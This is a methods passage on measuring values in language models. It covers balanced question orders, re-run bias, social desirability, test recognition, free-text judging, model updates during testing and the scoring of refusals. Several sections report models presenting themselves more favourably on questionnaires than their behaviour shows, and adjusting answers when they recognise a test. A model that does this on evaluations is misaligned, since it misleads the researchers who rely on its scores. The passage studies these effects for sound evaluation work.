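Many items get the same answer in every order, so running all four orders on every item seems wasteful. A researcher with 200 four-option items could start with two orders each, for 400 calls, and add the other two only where the answers differ. If the answers differ on 60 items, the total is 520 calls instead of 800.

This saves money but can bias the scores. Take an item on which the model chooses "help" with probability 0.7 in every order. Its first two answers are both "help" 49% of the time, both something else 9% of the time, and different 42% of the time. If the researcher adds two runs only when the answers differ and averages all four, the average score in those cases is (1 + 1.4)/4 = 0.6. The expected score is then

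0.49 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.74

Making extra calls only when an item's first two answers disagree makes the model look more decided than it is. The extra calls bring those items' scores closer to their true values, but items whose first two answers happened to agree keep a score of 0 or 1. An item with a true value of 0.70 would average 0.74, and one with a true value of 0.30 would average 0.26. If the model favours autonomy on most items, its average autonomy score will therefore be too high.

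Discarding the first answers to the unstable items makes this worse, raising the expected score to 0.78, because the items that agreed by chance still keep their extreme scores. It is better to average the answers from the first two orders of every item and use the extra calls only to describe the unstable ones. Alternatively, the researcher can use the pilot only to choose items and score everything on new calls.

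Selecting items with a two-order check also distorts the measure of instability. If a model picks between two answers at random, the item will still pass half the time. Other items will fail by chance and look more stable on a retest.

Each model needs its own pilot, because a list of unstable items from an earlier model is a weak guide to which items will be unstable in a new one. Khan and colleagues measured how often each question's answer changed with order in two models, and the correlation between the models was only 0.27. Even within the smaller model, the correlation between the original and a version compressed to four bits was 0.20, although it was 0.95 with a more lightly compressed eight-bit version.

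Choosing combinations of items and variants at random avoids the selection problem. Didenko and colleagues describe PromptEval, a method that spreads calls over many prompt templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the results for the remaining combinations. It recovered the distribution of scores over 100 templates with only as many calls as it would take to run two of them in full. The method was tested on knowledge questions, so anyone using it for a value test would need to check some of the estimates against real calls.

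### Minimum designs for three kinds of claim

The designs below are for two-option items without letter labels, so they need no label mappings. They use the standard deviations from the earlier example, which should be replaced with estimates from a pilot study.

| Claim | Items | Variants and runs | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's average on one value | 400 | One variant per item, and the other three on 50 random items | 550 |
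| A difference between two models | 200 | Both directions × both orders, once each | 800 |
| A model's answer to one item | 1 | Both directions × both orders, ten runs each | 40 |

For the average, each combination of direction and order should go to a random quarter of the items. The 95% interval is then about ±0.05. With 100 items it would be about ±0.10, which may be enough to show that a model leans clearly one way. The 50 items with all four variants show how often the answers depend on form, but each of these items should count no more than any other in the average.

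Every model in a comparison needs to be tested on the same items and variants. Models tend to favour autonomy on many of the same items, so the researcher should analyse the difference between two models' scores on each item. If the two models' item scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.023, compared with 0.043 if each model had its own set of 200 items.

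With a standard error of 0.023, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.065. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 1,000 items, which agrees with a power calculation by Miller that Didenko and colleagues cite. A benchmark with 225 scenarios can't reliably rank models that differ by only 0.03, however many times it repeats each scenario.

When a claim is about a single item, testing more items can't help. The researcher should report each variant separately, because an average can hide differences between them. Each variant needs at least ten runs. Even then, a model that gives an answer 75% of the time will give it in all ten runs in about 6% of tests.

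With only one item, a researcher can test every order of the options. A four-option version of the restaurant item has 24 orders, so ten runs of each take 240 calls. A few paraphrases are also worth adding, because Huang found that wording accounted for much of the variation between forms. If "help" is the most common answer in every variant, the researcher can say that the model favours helping in this case. If it is the most common answer only when listed first, the result to report is the model's answer for each position of "help".

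## Checking what a balanced test still cannot correct

Balancing cancels a model's tendency to choose the first option or the word "agree" because that tendency favours each side in half of the variants. If something favours the same side in every variant, its effect stays in the value score, however many variants a researcher runs.

### When b is zero and the score still misleads

*Social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is one such influence, as Meyer and colleagues note. Adding a term d for it to the forward average F and the reversed average R shows why:

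F = θ + d + b

R = 2m − (θ + d) + b

Adding half the difference between F and R to the midpoint m gives θ + d. The test can't separate the value θ from the desirability effect d, because both move the answers in exactly the same way.

Suppose a test of honesty includes "An assistant should tell users about serious flaws in their plans" and the reverse, "An assistant should hide serious flaws in users' plans". On a five-point scale, a model averages 4.8 on the forward statements and 1.2 on the reversed ones. Its bias b is (4.8 + 1.2)/2 − 3 = 0, and its value score is 3 + (4.8 − 1.2)/2 = 4.8. It also gives the same answers in every order and every run.

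Suppose 100 users show the model weak business plans. Raters score its replies from 1 (hides the flaws) to 5 (states them plainly), and the average is 3.6. If the two scales are comparable, θ is 3.6 and d is 1.2. The score of 4.8 accurately reflects which statements the model endorses, but someone who chose the model for its candour would find it less candid than that score suggests.

Real profiles are ambiguous in the same way. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in a human sample. It also scored higher than that sample on openness and agreeableness, and about the same on extraversion. The questionnaire scores can't show whether GPT-5 behaves more conscientiously than most people or only describes itself that way.

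### Measuring and reducing desirability

A researcher can measure how much a model can improve its image on a test. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models a personality questionnaire under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, so they could also check whether the test recovered the right profiles. For each trait, they divided the average shift between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the shifts. For example, an average shift of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6 gives an effect of 1.5.

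With ordinary rating scales, the effects were consistently large. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and asked the models which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much. The paired statements concerned different traits but were about equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale, so a bias toward desirable answers should have little influence on the choice. The effects became much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the assigned personalities, although the trade-off between reducing the effects and matching the personalities varied by model.

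The restaurant item can work in the same way if people find both options equally respectable. Raters can score each option separately before the test, and the researcher can then pair options with similar scores. Each pair still needs to appear in both orders.

Paired choices show only relative preferences. A model that picks honesty over kindness may value both highly or neither. Counting its picks makes this worse, because 30 pairs always produce 30 picks, so a higher count for one value forces a lower count for another. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model that treats each choice as the difference in appeal between two statements and estimates the traits from all the choices together.

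Comparing answers under the two instructions can also miss bias. If a model's "honest" answers are already as flattering as possible, asking it to make a good impression changes nothing, and the model looks unbiased. A small shift therefore suggests little bias only when the honest answers had room to become more flattering.

### Recognising the test

A model's training data may include a well-known questionnaire, or the model may infer from the wording what a new one measures. Salecha and colleagues found that models described themselves more favourably when they were given many personality questions at once, which makes a test easier to recognise. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites evidence that this effect was larger in more recent models, though those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

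Reversing statements does not correct for a model recognising an honesty test, because the model can adjust its answers to both versions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that standard questionnaires contain far more words that reveal what is being measured than everyday user requests do. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. Some of the original consistency therefore probably came from the models recognising what the items had in common.

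For a value test, writing new items that describe a situation without naming the value is safer. A researcher can also disguise a sample of existing items and compare scores on the two versions. A lower score on the disguised items suggests that the model recognized the originals, but the rewriting may also have weakened the items' connection to the value, so researchers should check that connection first.

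### Asking for the decision in free text

Another check is to ask for the same judgment in a different format. In Huang's free-text protocol, the model receives a dilemma and two courses of action, then writes in its own words what it would do. The prompt contains no option letters, rating scale or "yes" and "no". A second model, the judge, records which course the first model chose, or that it chose neither.

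Huang used judges from two model families, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to anything. In the 22,471 cases where both judges found a commitment, they never named opposite courses of action. Judge models can have position and label biases too, so Huang swapped the order of the judges' options in one check and used neutral labels in another. Neither change reversed any recorded decision.

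Deciding whether a reply commits to a course of action is harder. Huang classified 120 difficult replies himself without seeing the judges' verdicts, and on this question he agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78%. A researcher using this method should keep "no clear commitment" as a category and have people read a sample of those replies.

The recorded decisions matched the models' balanced yes/no answers as closely as their graded ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 in both cases. The models therefore ranked the dilemmas in much the same way in all three formats, which is good evidence that balancing recovered a judgment that doesn't depend on the format.

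Agreement between the three formats is weaker evidence about social desirability, because they all use the same stories and all openly require a moral judgment. A model that tends to give respectable answers could do so in all three. A correlation also wouldn't show whether one format shifted every stance equally towards following moral rules, so a report should include the average difference between formats.

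### When questionnaires and replies disagree

Agreement is much lower when the situation changes along with the answer format. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared questionnaire scores with the probabilities that eight open-weight models assigned to possible replies to real users. The replies came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 requests with five replies each. Ratings from 681 people linked many of the replies to particular values. For each value, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies linked to it, then ranked the values by these averages.

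Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They got the answers in three ways: from the probability of the answer label, from the probability of the whole answer, and from generated text. They then asked the models to rate actions in everyday scenarios. One question was how important family is, and in a matching scenario, a person's spouse suggests that her elderly parents move in with them.

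| Comparison | What changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Free text and graded ratings (Huang) | Answer format | 0.87 (median) |
| Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire | Some of the items | 0.74 (mean) |
| Questionnaires and probabilities of replies to users | Format and situation | 0.31 and 0.28 (means) |
| Survey answers and ratings of actions (Shen and colleagues) | Question and situation | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |

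The rows are not strictly comparable. Huang correlated results across dilemmas, while the second and third rows compare the rankings of ten values. Huang also tested leading proprietary models, whereas the other studies used open ones. The 0.74 is probably inflated, because psychologists adapted the shorter questionnaire from the longer one. Still, the pattern suggests that a model's answers carry over better to a new answer format than to a new situation.

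Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. Social desirability may affect the questionnaire scores more. In all eight models, power ranked higher by reply probabilities than on the longer questionnaire, as one would expect if models avoid claiming that they want power. But hedonism ranked lower in all eight, which is harder to explain this way.

The reply probabilities might have faults too. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, which penalises long replies. When they corrected for length, some correlations changed, but agreement between methods remained clearly lower than agreement between questionnaires. A model can also assign some probability to a reply that it would rarely write. The researchers ranked the five candidates together with ten replies the model had written, and the best candidate typically came fourth out of 15, so at least some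 candidates were realistic.

Random error also weakens correlations. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If two methods each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.3. This may explain part of the weak result in Shen and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenarios and another model checked them. A researcher should therefore estimate each method's reliability before concluding that the methods measure different things.

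Human participants' questionnaire scores helped to predict which Value Portrait replies they found similar to their own thinking, even for participants whose data the researchers had set aside. It was therefore reasonable to expect some agreement between the questionnaires and Value Portrait in models too. Across models, however, the correlation with the longer questionnaire ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

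When two well-balanced and reliable methods disagree, the researcher should report both results and limit each claim to the setting tested, as in "endorses honesty in statements". A new test format also needs balancing, since Meyer and colleagues found that behavioural tasks, such as choices between gambles, were at least as vulnerable to response bias as questionnaires.

### Changes in the model during the test

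A provider can change how a hosted model behaves without changing its name. Anthropic says the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 refers to fixed weights, but it can still update the surrounding software, including safety filters and request routing. Huang compared the model's answers in June and August 2026 and found other differences besides the drop in position preference described earlier.

With reasoning set to low, the model wrote out some reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none by August. It had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

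Such a change can look like a value if the variants run at different times. For example, a model might have a value score θ of 3.8 and a bias b of 0.2. A researcher runs all the forward statements first and gets an average of 4.0. Then an update lowers b to −0.2, so the reversed statements average 2.0 instead of 2.4. The formulas give a value score of 3 + (4.0 − 2.0)/2 = 4.0, which is 0.2 too high, even though the model's values have not changed.

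If half of each set had run before the update and half after, the averages would have been 3.8 and 2.2, and the value score would have been correct. A researcher should therefore run the calls for all variants in random order within a short period. Mixing the calls protects the score from a change in b, but if the value itself changes, the score will be an average of the old and new values.

Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test helps detect changes during the test. Huang acknowledges that he did not interleave his variants but collected the data one question form at a time. For 13 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this took a week or more, so he can't fully separate the effects of question form and collection date.

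The way a researcher accesses the model can also affect the results. By default, Anthropic's command-line program added a 17,766-character software engineering prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to Huang's questions. Researchers can avoid this by calling the provider's API directly and recording every setting.

### Missing answers can undo the balance

A balanced set of prompts may not return a balanced set of answers. Suppose a test has 100 autonomy items, each written in both directions. Half concern money and half concern dangerous drugs. The model would average 4.8 on the forward money statements and 2.8 on the reversed ones, and 3.6 on the forward drug statements and 4.0 on the reversed ones. Overall, F is 4.2 and R is 3.4, so the value score is 3.4 and b is 0.8.

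Suppose the model refuses every forward statement about drugs, such as "The law should let adults use dangerous drugs", but answers the reversed versions. The result then depends on how the researcher treats the refusals.

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | F | R | Value score | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals (true result) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 0.80 |
| Drop only the refused answers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.70 | 1.10 |
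| Drop both versions of each refused item | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Count each refusal as "neutral" | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.25 | 0.65 |

Dropping only the refused answers leaves forward statements about money to be compared with reversed statements about both money and drugs, so the autonomy score includes part of the difference between the topics. Dropping both versions of each refused statement restores the balance. The resulting score of 4.00 is correct for the money items but no longer describes the whole test.

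The most cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible scores. If the 50 missing answers had all been 1, F would have been 2.9 and the value score 2.75. If they had all been 5, F would have been 4.9 and the score 3.75. This range spans the midpoint, so the test can't show whether the model favours autonomy across both topics. The researcher can still report the score for money, along with the refusals on drugs.

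Shen and colleagues handle unreadable replies by dividing each one equally among the options. This never changes which option has the most votes, but it pulls the shares towards an even split. Suppose a model chooses "help" in 90% of its readable replies in both orders of the restaurant item. If every reply is readable in the first order but 40% are unreadable in the second, the share for "help" is 0.90 in the first and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 in the second. The researcher would see an order effect of 16 percentage points that comes entirely from the unreadable replies.

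A model can refuse a question in every variant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the two veterinary dilemmas in all of Huang's roughly 6,000 calls with the "approve" and "oppose" wordings, and in every call when he rewrote the whole question. GPT-5.6 Luna never refused either dilemma. Such refusals leave each model's variants balanced, but keeping the two dilemmas would mean comparing the models on different sets of questions, so Huang based his main comparison on the other 18.

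Some answers were unreadable. With A and B as labels, Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning gave a full set of usable answers for only 11 of those 18 dilemmas. With the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", it did so for eight. Any difference between the results for the two label pairs could therefore come partly from the change in dilemmas.

### What a published value test should report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a published test.

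| Information | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| The exact text of every variant, with its answer order and labels | Whether the reversals are true opposites and the orders are balanced |
| The number of items and the share reversed, for each value | How much response bias enters the usual score |
| Separate averages for forward and reversed items | The value score and b, and signs of misreading |
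| The flip rate and positional skew, with the number of orders | How often answers depend on order, and whether they favour a position |
| The number of runs per variant, and how often identical prompts got different answers | How much of the flip rate is random variation |
| Refusals and unreadable answers for each variant, and how the researchers scored them | Whether missing answers upset the balance |
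| The full model name, settings, method of access and dates of the calls | Whether the variants tested the same system |
| Results from at least one other format or situation | How far the finding extends beyond the test |

Publishing every prompt and reply with its date, as Huang does, lets readers calculate most of this themselves. They can also correct a scoring mistake or handle refusals differently. But they can't recover replies to variants the researchers never ran. If a test used only forward statements, or printed the options in only one order, its results describe only how the model answered those questions in that form.
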